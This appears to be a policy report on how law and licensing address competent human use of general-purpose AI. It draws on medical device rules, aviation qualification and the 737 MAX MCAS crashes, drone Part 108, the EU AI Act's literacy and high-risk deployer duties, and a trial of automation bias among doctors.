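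Martin and Peile (2026) argue that existing powers are enough to regulate ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. They say its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral, which would make it an unregulated medical device. Their argument depends on judging a product by its evident purpose, despite the company's disclaimer. This is more persuasive for a service with "Health" in its name than for a general chatbot that someone asks about a rash.

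Intention also matters in European and British law, where a language model comes under medical device rules when its maker intends it to influence clinical decisions, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. General-purpose models carry disclaimers against this use, but the public increasingly uses them that way anyway. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act would treat an inconsistent disclaimer more strictly.

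The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a provider to define, estimate and reduce its product's risks. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a language model's general capabilities conflict with this approach, even after a company has adapted the model to one medical task. The model can still respond to requests outside that task, and the provider cannot easily estimate the risk of requests it hasn't thought of.

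Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support without tying it to particular conditions, but they concede that nobody knows the best way to assess its safety and effectiveness. Groups representing clinicians and healthcare organisations have asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for how these devices perform. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The groups have an obvious interest in avoiding liability, but if they are right, the prescription rule would work badly here even for medical uses, because it depends on a practitioner who can judge the device.

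## How does aviation qualify people for situations nobody listed?

An airline captain, like a doctor, must handle cases that no rule-maker foresaw. Medicine prepares doctors for them mainly through one broad licence, while aviation uses several layers of qualification. Some apply to a particular type of aircraft, and others are much the same whatever the pilot flies.

### From the certificate to the airline

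In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the rules for every layer.

| Layer | What it requires | What the FAA must know about the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot certificate | Written, oral and flight tests, and normally at least 40 hours' flying for a private pilot, 250 for a commercial pilot and 1,500 for an airline captain | Very little |
| Category and class ratings | Training and a flight test in a broad kind of aircraft, such as aeroplanes with more than one engine | Its general kind |
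| Type rating | Training and a test on one aircraft's systems, limits and emergency drills, for any jet and any aircraft above 12,500 pounds | The exact type |
| Recurrent checks | For an airline captain, a proficiency check every year, with simulator training or a second check in between | The exact type |
| Airline certificate and operations specifications | Qualified managers, an approved training programme and a document setting out what the airline may do | The exact type, and where and how the airline will fly it |

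Much of what pilots learn for the certificate applies to any aircraft, such as how weather develops, why wings stall and who gives way to whom. Examiners also expect candidates to spot and manage the risks in each task. A private pilot with a single-engine rating can legally fly most light single-engine aeroplanes, including models they have never sat in, although features such as a tailwheel require extra instruction. Aviation rules reserve most aircraft-specific training for complicated aircraft that can kill many people, and rely on general training for the rest.

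Type ratings and airline checks depend on an aircraft that behaves the same way every time, because instructors have to reproduce its behaviour in a simulator. Crews use the simulator to rehearse faults that most of them will never meet in the air. For example, an examiner can shut down an engine at the worst moment of take-off and compare the crew's response with a written standard.

The airline needs its own permission, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 119*. Its operations specifications list the kinds of flying it may do, the aircraft and areas it may use, and conditions such as the minimum visibility for landing. A captain skilled enough to land in thicker fog may not do so unless the airline is approved for it. The airline must get approval before doing anything new, so this layer of approval depends on a list of uses as well as a defined machine.

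### When no procedure exists

Section 91.3 of the US flight rules makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from any of the general operating rules as far as the emergency demands. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards. This wide discretion lasts only as long as the emergency, and pilots receive it only after they have been tested through the other layers.

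In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move the flight controls. The manufacturer and the FAA had thought this so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. Captain Al Haynes, his crew and an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

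Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board later had other DC-10 pilots attempt the landing in a simulator. They concluded that training for it would not help, because a crew would have to control too many things at once. Haynes gave much of the credit to crew resource management, a course United had taught since the early 1980s on how crews share information and question their captain. Its lessons apply in any cockpit with more than one pilot.

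One crew is poor evidence of how often general skill saves an aircraft, but the case shows that such skill can work where no list could have helped. Although the situation was new, Haynes and his crew were still doing the job they had trained for and never had to work out what the flight was for. The instruments and the view from the window also soon showed them whether each change of thrust had helped. An office worker who turns from a contract to a scan has neither a fixed job nor such quick feedback. Aviation therefore supports licensing people for unlisted *situations* much more strongly than for unlisted *purposes*.

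### A function missing from the manual

General judgement also requires a roughly correct idea of how the machine works. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, lacked one. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time.

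The MAX shared a type rating with the older 737s, so pilots who held that rating needed only a course on the differences. An FAA group grades such courses from Level A, which can be just reading, to Level E, which requires a full simulator or the aircraft itself. The group approved a Level B course for the MAX, and pilots could complete it on a computer. Neither the course nor the pilots' manual explained MCAS. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

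Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. The software at first worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about this change. The admission was part of an agreement that deferred Boeing's prosecution for conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

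On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS shortly after Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times before the crew lost control and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

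Indonesia's investigators identified nine contributing factors in the first crash, including the reliance on one sensor, a repair shop's miscalibration of that sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, and the absence of MCAS from manuals and training. Boeing had assumed that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because a failure would look like a "runaway stabiliser". Every 737 pilot memorises a drill for that, which is to switch off the electric motor and turn a wheel by hand. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by simulating the stabiliser's movement without the other alarms that a bad sensor produces. The accident crews also had to cope with a shaking control column and conflicting readings of speed and altitude.

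A manufacturer's disclosure does not strictly limit how competent users can be. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew met the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third, off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabiliser motor and flew on to Jakarta, although nobody had told them that MCAS existed.

Disclosure was not enough to make pilots safe either. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA warned airlines about the fault and reminded them of the procedure for handling it. The Ethiopian crew switched off the trim motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. Flight data indicate that they turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report concentrated on MCAS, but US and French investigators objected that it neglected the crew's performance, including their failure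 to reduce thrust.

Boeing left MCAS, an automatic flight control function, out of the 737 MAX pilot manuals, so instructors could not teach pilots about it, examiners could not test them on it, and airlines could not ask for more practice. Whether a crew coped when MCAS activated in error depended on which pilots were flying.

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after changes to the aircraft and the training. MCAS now compares the two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back. Pilots had to complete simulator training that included an MCAS demonstration, a runaway stabiliser corrected by hand and a false sensor reading at take-off. The redesign probably did at least as much for safety as the training, because it made the fault much easier for crews to handle.

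Boeing knew what MCAS did and could have explained it in a page, but developers of general-purpose models do not know all the ways their models can fail. The late change to MCAS is a closer parallel. Developers also change models already in use, so a course that was accurate for last month's model may be wrong about the current one.

### How automation affects a trained pilot

Pilots can also lose skills because the autopilot does most of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and interrupted them at intervals to ask what they were thinking about.

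The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles. Many struggled to track the aircraft's position without a map display, decide on the next navigation step, or recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds tended to wander from the flight while the automation was running did worse on these tasks.

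A larger study was less reassuring about manual control. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a simulated landing approach by hand, using only basic instrument readings. They compared captains with first officers, and short-haul pilots with long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings a month. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

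The two results are compatible, because sixteen pilots are too few to reveal a modest decline, and a pilot can be less precise than a colleague but still fly acceptably. Long-haul pilots also fly larger aircraft, so a lack of practice may not explain the whole gap. But both studies undermine the idea that people stay competent once they qualify. People also need the abilities that weakened in the 747 simulator, such as noticing a failed instrument, to supervise automation, and supervising alone may be a poor way to maintain them. Airlines can at least detect a decline through regular checks, which most workplace AI courses lack.

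### Moving responsibility from the pilot to the company

Drone rules began by certifying individuals. Part 107, which the FAA introduced in 2016 for drones weighing less than 55 pounds, requires whoever commands the flight to hold a remote pilot certificate. Another person may work the controls only under the direct supervision of a certificate holder who can take over immediately, according to the text of the rule reproduced by Rupprecht Law. Candidates take a multiple-choice test on subjects such as airspace, weather and regulations, but it does not assess whether they can fly, as the National Academies' *UAS Flight Proficiency Examination* (2026) points out.

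A Part 107 certificate does not specify a model of drone or a purpose. The same holder can photograph a wedding and inspect a roof, so the certificate is the closest thing in aviation to a licence for using a general tool. The FAA can allow this partly because the rules limit the harm a mistake can do. The drone must be small, and it must normally stay low and within the pilot's sight.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a different approach, called Part 108, for drones of up to 1,320 pounds that fly beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS). The operating company would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for safety, and flight coordinators who watch over the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

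The FAA's main reason is that automation has already taken over much of the pilot's role. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, quotes parts of the agency's explanation in a guide to the proposal. The FAA reasons that a pilot on board a crewed aircraft controls the flight and keeps it safe, but drones have nobody on board and the industry increasingly relies on technology to do that work. Part 107 tests individuals because many of them fly by hand and may not know the rules. Part 108 would transfer most of a pilot's functions to automated systems and make the company responsible for its staff, which the FAA calls a "corporate responsibility model".

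The supervisor would be the "final authority" over the safety of all the company's drones. Section 91.3 uses the same words for the pilot in command of one aircraft. The company would decide whether the supervisor had enough training, experience or expertise. Flight coordinators could give simple commands, such as a change of height or heading, but could not steer with a joystick. If a manufacturer showed the FAA that its drone needed no coordinator, the drone could fly without anyone watching.

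The FAA would drop the general certificate but keep a requirement that a coordinator have five hours' supervised experience within the past year on the specific make and model of drone. An employer buying a chatbot can more easily do the opposite and teach only general lessons.

The proposal also calls for government security checks, including fingerprints and criminal records, on supervisors and coordinators. These checks address deliberate misuse rather than accidents.

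Critics doubt that companies will train their staff properly if nobody tests the result. Pilot Institute, which sells pilot training, points out that dispatchers who help to plan crewed airline flights need a certificate and 200 hours of approved training. In comments to the FAA reported by DroneXL (2025), it warns that drone companies could devise minimal courses, and asks for a government exam for flight coordinators. Pilot Institute would gain from such a rule, but AOPA (2025), which represents aircraft owners and pilots, also asks for standard licences or at least a defined training standard that every company must meet.

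DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that other commenters object to the loss of manual control, arguing that it would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots. Training is of little use to someone who has no way to take over. The FAA could reply that someone watching several drones at a distance is unlikely to fly one well at short notice, and the evidence on pilots' loss of practice lends this some support.

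Automation can also repeat a mistake across a fleet. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones, each weighing over 50 pounds, struck the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other. Nobody was hurt. AOPA (2025) declined to speculate about the cause in its formal comments but said the crashes seemed to indicate a systemic problem. If so, better training for each coordinator would matter less than the company's ability to notice the first crash and stop the second flight.

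AOPA's main objection is that pilots of crewed aircraft would have to give way to drones in much US airspace unless they broadcast their position electronically. AOPA cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which estimated that pilots near airports had far less than a 50% chance of seeing a small drone, and well under 10% for the smallest models. The rule would therefore require pilots to avoid drones they usually cannot see, which no training can teach them to do.

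The FAA has since asked for more comments on this part of the proposal. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and had not been published by 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline.

Smaller companies also say that the paperwork would favour large ones. Much of it exists because the FAA would need detailed information about each operation. A permit for lower-risk flights would cover only one of eight types of operation, such as package delivery or aerial surveying, and would limit the size of the fleet. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which would require a closer review, a formal safety management system and a training programme. The FAA would approve every area of operation, manufacturers would set limits for their drones, and companies would record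 the purpose and path of each flight. Pilot Institute complains that the proposal doesn't provide for future uses outside the eight types.

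## What does the EU AI Act ask of deployers when a system has no fixed purpose?

The EU AI Act also starts from a list, Annex III, which names high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and migration. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive but can amend it through a formal procedure. An organisation that uses AI for a listed purpose will owe strict duties, including putting competent people in charge of the system. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also count as high-risk, under a separate rule. For all other uses, the Act's only competence requirement is the general literacy duty in Article 4.

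A tool that only scores loan applicants stays in one risk category, but a chatbot's use can move between categories from one request to the next, and the user may not notice. A deployer's duties therefore depend on how the chatbot's purpose is determined under the law.

### The literacy duty before and after July 2026

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025. According to Interface, it originally required organisations that provide or deploy AI to do what they could to give "a sufficient level of AI literacy" to their staff and anyone else who operated AI for them, such as contractors. No other jurisdiction has imposed a binding duty of this kind across its whole economy. The duty reaches many employers, since 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees, and 55% of large ones, used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat figures cited by Interface.

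The word "sufficient" was hard to apply to a system with no fixed purpose. An employer with a credit-scoring tool could work out roughly what its staff needed to know from the tool's one job, but the Act did not specify what staff knowledge should be sufficient for when the system was a chatbot.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The Commission and national governments would instead have encouraged organisations to train their staff. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law.

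The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament agreed on a smaller change, which weakened the duty but left it with organisations. They negotiated the compromise on 6 May 2026, and the Council's ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). AI Campus welcomed it as a pragmatic adjustment in *EU AI Act* (2026). AI Campus offers AI courses, so it may benefit from employers still having to provide training.

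The new wording, in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the consolidated text, under which providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The text explicitly does not require them to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

The old duty set a vague target for what staff should know, though the phrase "to their best extent" limited it to what an organisation could reasonably achieve. An inspector could have asked whether a firm's staff knew enough. Under the new version, the inspector can ask what the firm did to help them learn and whether those steps suited the people and the systems involved. A firm that ran a sensible course has probably complied, even if its staff learned nothing from it.

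After the amendment, an employer choosing its measures must still consider what its staff already know, the people on whom they will use the AI, and "the context the AI systems are to be used in". Because that context includes future use, an employer that hands out a chatbot has to form a view of what people will do with it, even though nobody will test whether they learned to do it well.

National market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check whether products comply with EU law, enforce Article 4. They could begin only on 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy*. By then the new wording had been in force for a week, so the stricter duty was law for almost eighteen months while no authority could enforce it. Private claims were possible during that time, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's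 AI literacy Q&As*.

Article 99 of the Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for many breaches, but it does not list Article 4, the AI literacy duty, among them. The National Law Review reports the Commission's view that penalties for breaching this duty depend on national law, so the same failure could cost a firm more in one member state than in another. Germany's federal parliament passed an implementing law on 11 June 2026 that makes the Bundesnetzagentur the central authority and puts BaFin, the financial supervisor, in charge of the financial sector, according to Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026).

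### Competence for the uses on the list

The rule for high-risk systems is much stricter. Under Article 26(2), a deployer must assign human oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them in the job. Authority matters as much as knowledge, because a junior assistant who sees that a system keeps rejecting good candidates cannot oversee it properly if only a director can switch it off.

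Two other articles help a deployer work out what competence is needed. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures for overseeing it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that an overseer can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The overseer must also be able to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

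These duties build on one another. The system's purpose determines what the instructions must cover, and the deployer learns from the instructions what an overseer has to understand. The deployer needs to know this to judge whether a particular employee can do the job. For a credit-scoring product, the result resembles a pilot's type rating, because the employee learns one system used for one task. If a product has no stated purpose, the deployer has no task-specific instructions against which to judge the employee.

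Even for a specialised product, the Act requires no set number of training hours, exam or minimum number of supervised cases, unlike the US rules for reading mammograms. European standards bodies are supposed to supply technical detail on the high-risk requirements, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing that has since been updated, reports that they had published one standard by October 2026, on quality management at companies that provide AI systems. The missing standards were one reason lawmakers postponed the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

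A deployer who breaches Article 26 will then risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. For a small firm with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum would be €150,000.

A high-risk system remains high-risk even when its user is competent. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines of May 2026 that classification depends only on the intended purpose, and that a provider cannot turn a high-risk system into a low-risk one by requiring a human to check it. The AI Act also requires the provider to give full instructions however expert the user is, whereas American medical device law excuses the maker from writing directions for the public when a licensed practitioner is involved.

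### How a chatbot acquires a purpose

Because the provider states a system's intended purpose, it might try to avoid the high-risk rules by saying as little as possible about uses. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines is meant to prevent this by treating a broadly marketed system as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them. The European Commission would apply this paragraph in particular where the system can be used in these ways and the provider could reasonably foresee such uses.

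An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material contradicts it. The Commission would look at the instructions, contracts, usage policy, advertising and technical documents together, and expects the limits to be clear, concrete and coherent across all of them. For example, a provider could not rely on a clause forbidding use in recruitment if its home page promoted the system to recruiters.

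DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes the effect of paragraph 12 of the guidelines as a presumption that broadly marketed tools have high-risk purposes, and warns that rebutting it may be hard. Many providers of general-purpose AI advertise their products for human resources, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which overlap with uses listed in Annex III. If the Commission keeps paragraph 12 and the courts agree with it, some of the most widely used chatbots will be high-risk systems unless their providers change how they market them.

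The deployer can also change the purpose. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The provision expressly covers general-purpose AI systems.

DLA Piper's competing reading, that the user defines the purpose, is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the use intended by the provider, or with the Commission's statement that "intended to be used" means the same thing. In many cases both readings make the user responsible, since a user who picks a high-risk purpose may become a provider under Article 25 anyway. But when the provider has invited every use, the user would be responsible under DLA Piper's principle and the provider under paragraph 12.

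Neither reading settles what counts as modifying a system's purpose, and the Act does not state where misuse ends and modification begins. An employee who asks a letter-writing chatbot to choose between job applicants may be misusing it, which under the Act means using it outside its intended purpose. Or the employee might have given the system a new, high-risk purpose and so made the employer a provider. A single question looks more like misuse, while building a screening tool on top of the chatbot, with standing instructions and a link to the applicants' files, looks like modification.

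The Commission could clear this up, but it appears not to have done so by early December 2026. It consulted on the draft high-risk guidelines until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). It was also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a list of the Commission's plans for 2026, which includes those guidelines and others on the duties of deployers. None of these documents will bind a court, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority.

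### A small firm ranks its applicants

Suppose a furniture maker with 40 employees advertises for a bookkeeper in early 2028 and receives 200 applications. The firm has a general chatbot, which it bought to write letters and summarise documents. This section calls the company that sells the chatbot the vendor rather than the provider, because the legal role of provider may pass from that company to the furniture maker.

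Two office workers start by asking the chatbot to copy each applicant's qualifications and past jobs into a table. This use is probably not high-risk under the Act, which exempts systems on the Annex III list that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. The Commission's examples of exempt systems include one that organises information from CVs into a searchable database. Scheduling interviews and acknowledging applications are also exempt.

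The table is still too long to read, so one of them asks the chatbot for the best ten candidates in order. That request makes the firm's use of the chatbot high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a standard example of high-risk AI. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that produces a "top 5" list is high-risk even when recruiters can override it, because its ranking is a primary input to their decision. The exemption for minor tasks almost certainly doesn't apply, because it never covers profiling, which means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as likely performance at work.

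Other requests in the same hiring round may or may not be high-risk. A system that writes a job description from skills the manager has listed would normally be exempt, but one that determines which skills the job needs would be high-risk. An applicant's use of the same chatbot to improve a CV would not be high-risk, because it happens outside the employer's selection process. The firm could not avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the work into steps that look harmless. The Commission would assess linked components together, including in systems of AI agents, if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

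Who owes what then depends on how the vendor sold the chatbot.

| | Vendor did not consistently exclude recruitment | Vendor clearly excluded recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Status of the chatbot as sold** | High-risk, under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines | Not high-risk on account of recruitment |
| **Provider for the ranking use** | The vendor | Probably the furniture maker, under Article 25(1)(c) |
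| **Main duties of the vendor** | Manage risks, document and assess the system, supply instructions for ranking and register the system | Few for this use, and no duty to hand over the documentation |
| **Main duties of the furniture maker** | Follow the instructions, appoint a competent overseer, monitor the system, keep logs and inform applicants | The same duties as a deployer, plus those of a provider |
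| **Literacy duty under Article 4** | Both companies, for their own staff | Both companies, for their own staff |

If the vendor did not exclude recruitment, the furniture maker is an ordinary deployer of a high-risk system. It must use the chatbot according to the vendor's instructions and appoint someone competent to oversee the ranking. It must make sure the data it enters are relevant and representative, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. This is demanding but possible for a firm of that size if the vendor has written instructions for ranking people. A vendor that never thought of its chatbot as a recruitment tool may have written none. The vendor would then be breaking the law, but the office workers would still have no instructions to learn from.

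If the vendor clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, the furniture maker is in a much worse position, because it must set up a risk management system, write technical documentation, show that the chatbot ranks people accurately enough, carry out a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Act lets small firms simplify some of the paperwork, but it doesn't give them the information they would need to complete it, such as how the vendor trained the model and what data it used.

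Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to give whoever takes over its role information and technical access. That obligation doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that makes the furniture maker a provider therefore removes its right to the vendor's help. A firm of 40 people can't realistically meet a provider's duties without that help, so its only sensible course is to stop ranking applicants with the chatbot.

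Lawmakers may have wanted this result. The vendor said its product was unsuitable for choosing staff, and a rule that makes it very expensive to ignore the vendor gives employers a reason to listen. Unfortunately, only employers who know about the rule have that reason. The office workers have probably never heard of Article 25, and they saw no warning when their request changed from copying to ranking.

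The furniture maker could argue that it never modified anything, since the chatbot's documents still exclude recruitment and two employees merely misused it for an afternoon. If a court accepted this, the ranking might fall outside the high-risk rules, and the applicants would have data protection and discrimination law but not the oversight that the AI Act requires. A court would have good reason to resist that outcome, at least if the firm used the chatbot repeatedly or its managers knew. The firm's argument is stronger if an employee used a personal account against company policy, because a deployer is an organisation that uses a system "under its authority", and it is doubtful that this use was under the firm's authority.

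If the vendor excludes recruitment in its terms but advertises the chatbot to hiring managers, the Commission would disregard the exclusion and treat the vendor as the provider of a high-risk system. The furniture maker would then have only the duties in the table's first column. To find out which duties it has, a small employer would have to judge whether the vendor's contract and advertising are consistent.

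Until 2 December 2027, none of the high-risk duties apply to this firm. If its staff use a chatbot to rank applicants now, the AI Act's only competence requirement is the literacy duty. The European Commission notes that a transitional rule also exempts some systems already on the market, but only until their design changes significantly. Vendors change chatbots so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

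### Is the literacy duty vague or adaptable?

The furniture maker could have prevented its problem just by telling its office workers that they may use the chatbot to organise applications but not to judge applicants. Article 4 does not specifically require that lesson. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, considers this openness deliberate, because needs differ so much that "there is no one-size-fits-all solution". Employers may choose the content and format of training, as long as their decisions are "plausible and understandable". They do not need a certificate, an AI officer or advance approval.

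The regulator suggests that training begin with basic knowledge of data and AI, then cover the organisation's legal role and the systems it uses, and end with lessons for particular roles. It recommends refresher courses when systems change or new technologies create new areas of use. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can list a chatbot's uses. Because the literacy duty is continuing, an employer can adjust its training as it learns what people do with the chatbot, whereas a fixed syllabus in the Act would have become outdated.

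Annex III also helps because its list of high-risk uses is finite. An employer can list the requests staff must not make without permission, even though it can't predict everything they will ask a chatbot to do. The furniture maker would need only a few entries, such as ranking applicants, choosing whom to promote or dismiss, and monitoring employees' performance. It can teach these in an hour, and staff who have learned them can recognise a high-risk request without knowing the chatbot's other uses.

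But such a list covers only the harms lawmakers had in mind, mostly to health, safety and fundamental rights. It leaves out drafting a supplier contract and writing ordinary code that changes customer records. Both can do serious damage, but the employer's only duty under the Act in either case is the literacy duty.

In August 2026, Interface proposed a framework that would give that duty more structure. It has three cumulative tiers, based on how someone interacts with AI rather than on job title or seniority. At L0, the lowest tier, all staff would learn what AI is, which systems their employer uses, what can go wrong and whom to tell. At L1, people whose role requires them to use an AI system would be trained on that system, and the employer would explain in writing why the training suits their roles and risks. At L2, people assigned by their employer to operate or oversee high-risk systems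 would have a documented competence assessment, which the employer would review at least once a year or when the system changes.

The tiers work well when an employer buys a product for a known job. If the furniture maker had bought a recruitment-screening tool, it would have known from the purchase to train someone to L2. With the chatbot, the office workers were at L1, or L0 if they used it only occasionally. When one of them asked for a ranking, that person was doing L2 work without having been assigned to it or assessed for it. Interface allows people to move between tiers as their responsibilities change, which assumes that someone notices the change. The framework would therefore need a rule at the lower tiers requiring people to stop before making a high-risk request. Interface comes close to this by including appropriate use cases and routes for raising concerns at L0.

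Interface advises against introducing a certificate for AI literacy yet. It argues that certification could become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses, and that researchers should first develop a validated way to measure what people have learned. A 2024 review it cites found that existing AI literacy tests were designed for students or the general population, and that few had been checked beyond basic validity. The advice is sound, since an inspector could learn little from a certificate if nobody knows what the exam measures. But until a validated measure exists, inspectors will have to rely on attendance records and written explanations.

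Some legal scholars object more fundamentally that rules based on a system's purpose do not fit general-purpose AI. Without a purpose, the Act has no measure of a system's performance. Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue that evaluators also have no defined goal to test against.

Paragraph 12 answers the legal part of this objection by giving every broadly marketed system a purpose, so no provider can escape by staying vague. But it may make the practical part worse. A provider that is deemed to intend many high-risk uses would have to assess its chatbot for recruitment, exam marking, credit decisions and asylum claims, and write instructions from which an overseer could learn each use. Annex III lists these uses, so the provider's task is large but finite. Many providers will probably find it cheaper to exclude the high-risk uses, and small deployers that ignore the exclusion will then face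 the same problem as the furniture maker.

Defenders of the Act can reply that purpose belongs in the rules because harm depends on use. The furniture maker's chatbot was the same software when it ranked applicants as when it copied their details into a table, but a wrong ranking could keep someone from getting a job. A rule that ignored purpose would have to treat both requests alike, so it would either burden the harmless one or neglect the risky one. Critics are on their strongest ground when they object only that the Act bases the purpose mainly on the provider's documents, while a chatbot's purpose often first appears in what an employee types.

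The literacy duty is the part of the Act best suited to reaching that employee, but since July 2026 it has been the hardest to breach. The amended Article 4 requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, to adopt recommendations on literacy that include common objectives, and the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. If those objectives included recognising a high-risk request, an inspector could check whether a firm had tried to teach this skill, but still couldn't check whether anyone had learned it.

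## Does training or a professional licence make people use these models more safely?

An employer can show an inspector that its staff attended a course on AI, but finding out whether the course made them use AI more safely requires comparing what trained and untrained people do when a model is wrong. Few experiments have made that comparison. Several medical trials could not, because every doctor in them had already had the training.

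### Doctors with twenty hours of training

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether doctors with AI training would still follow a model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors, from several institutions in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Consulting the model's advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according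 to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These figures are averages over all six cases, three of which contained planted errors. If the errors did not lower accuracy in the other three, accuracy fell by about 23 points in the cases that contained them.

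Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads anyone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that supports them. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. So the Pakistani trial may have measured how doctors take advice in general, rather than any special deference to machines. It is still unclear whether a course can help them resist bad advice from either source.

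The trial doesn't show whether training helps, because both groups had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that a model with planted errors is worse than no model. The model was badly wrong in half of all cases, which is a much harsher test than most doctors will face at work.

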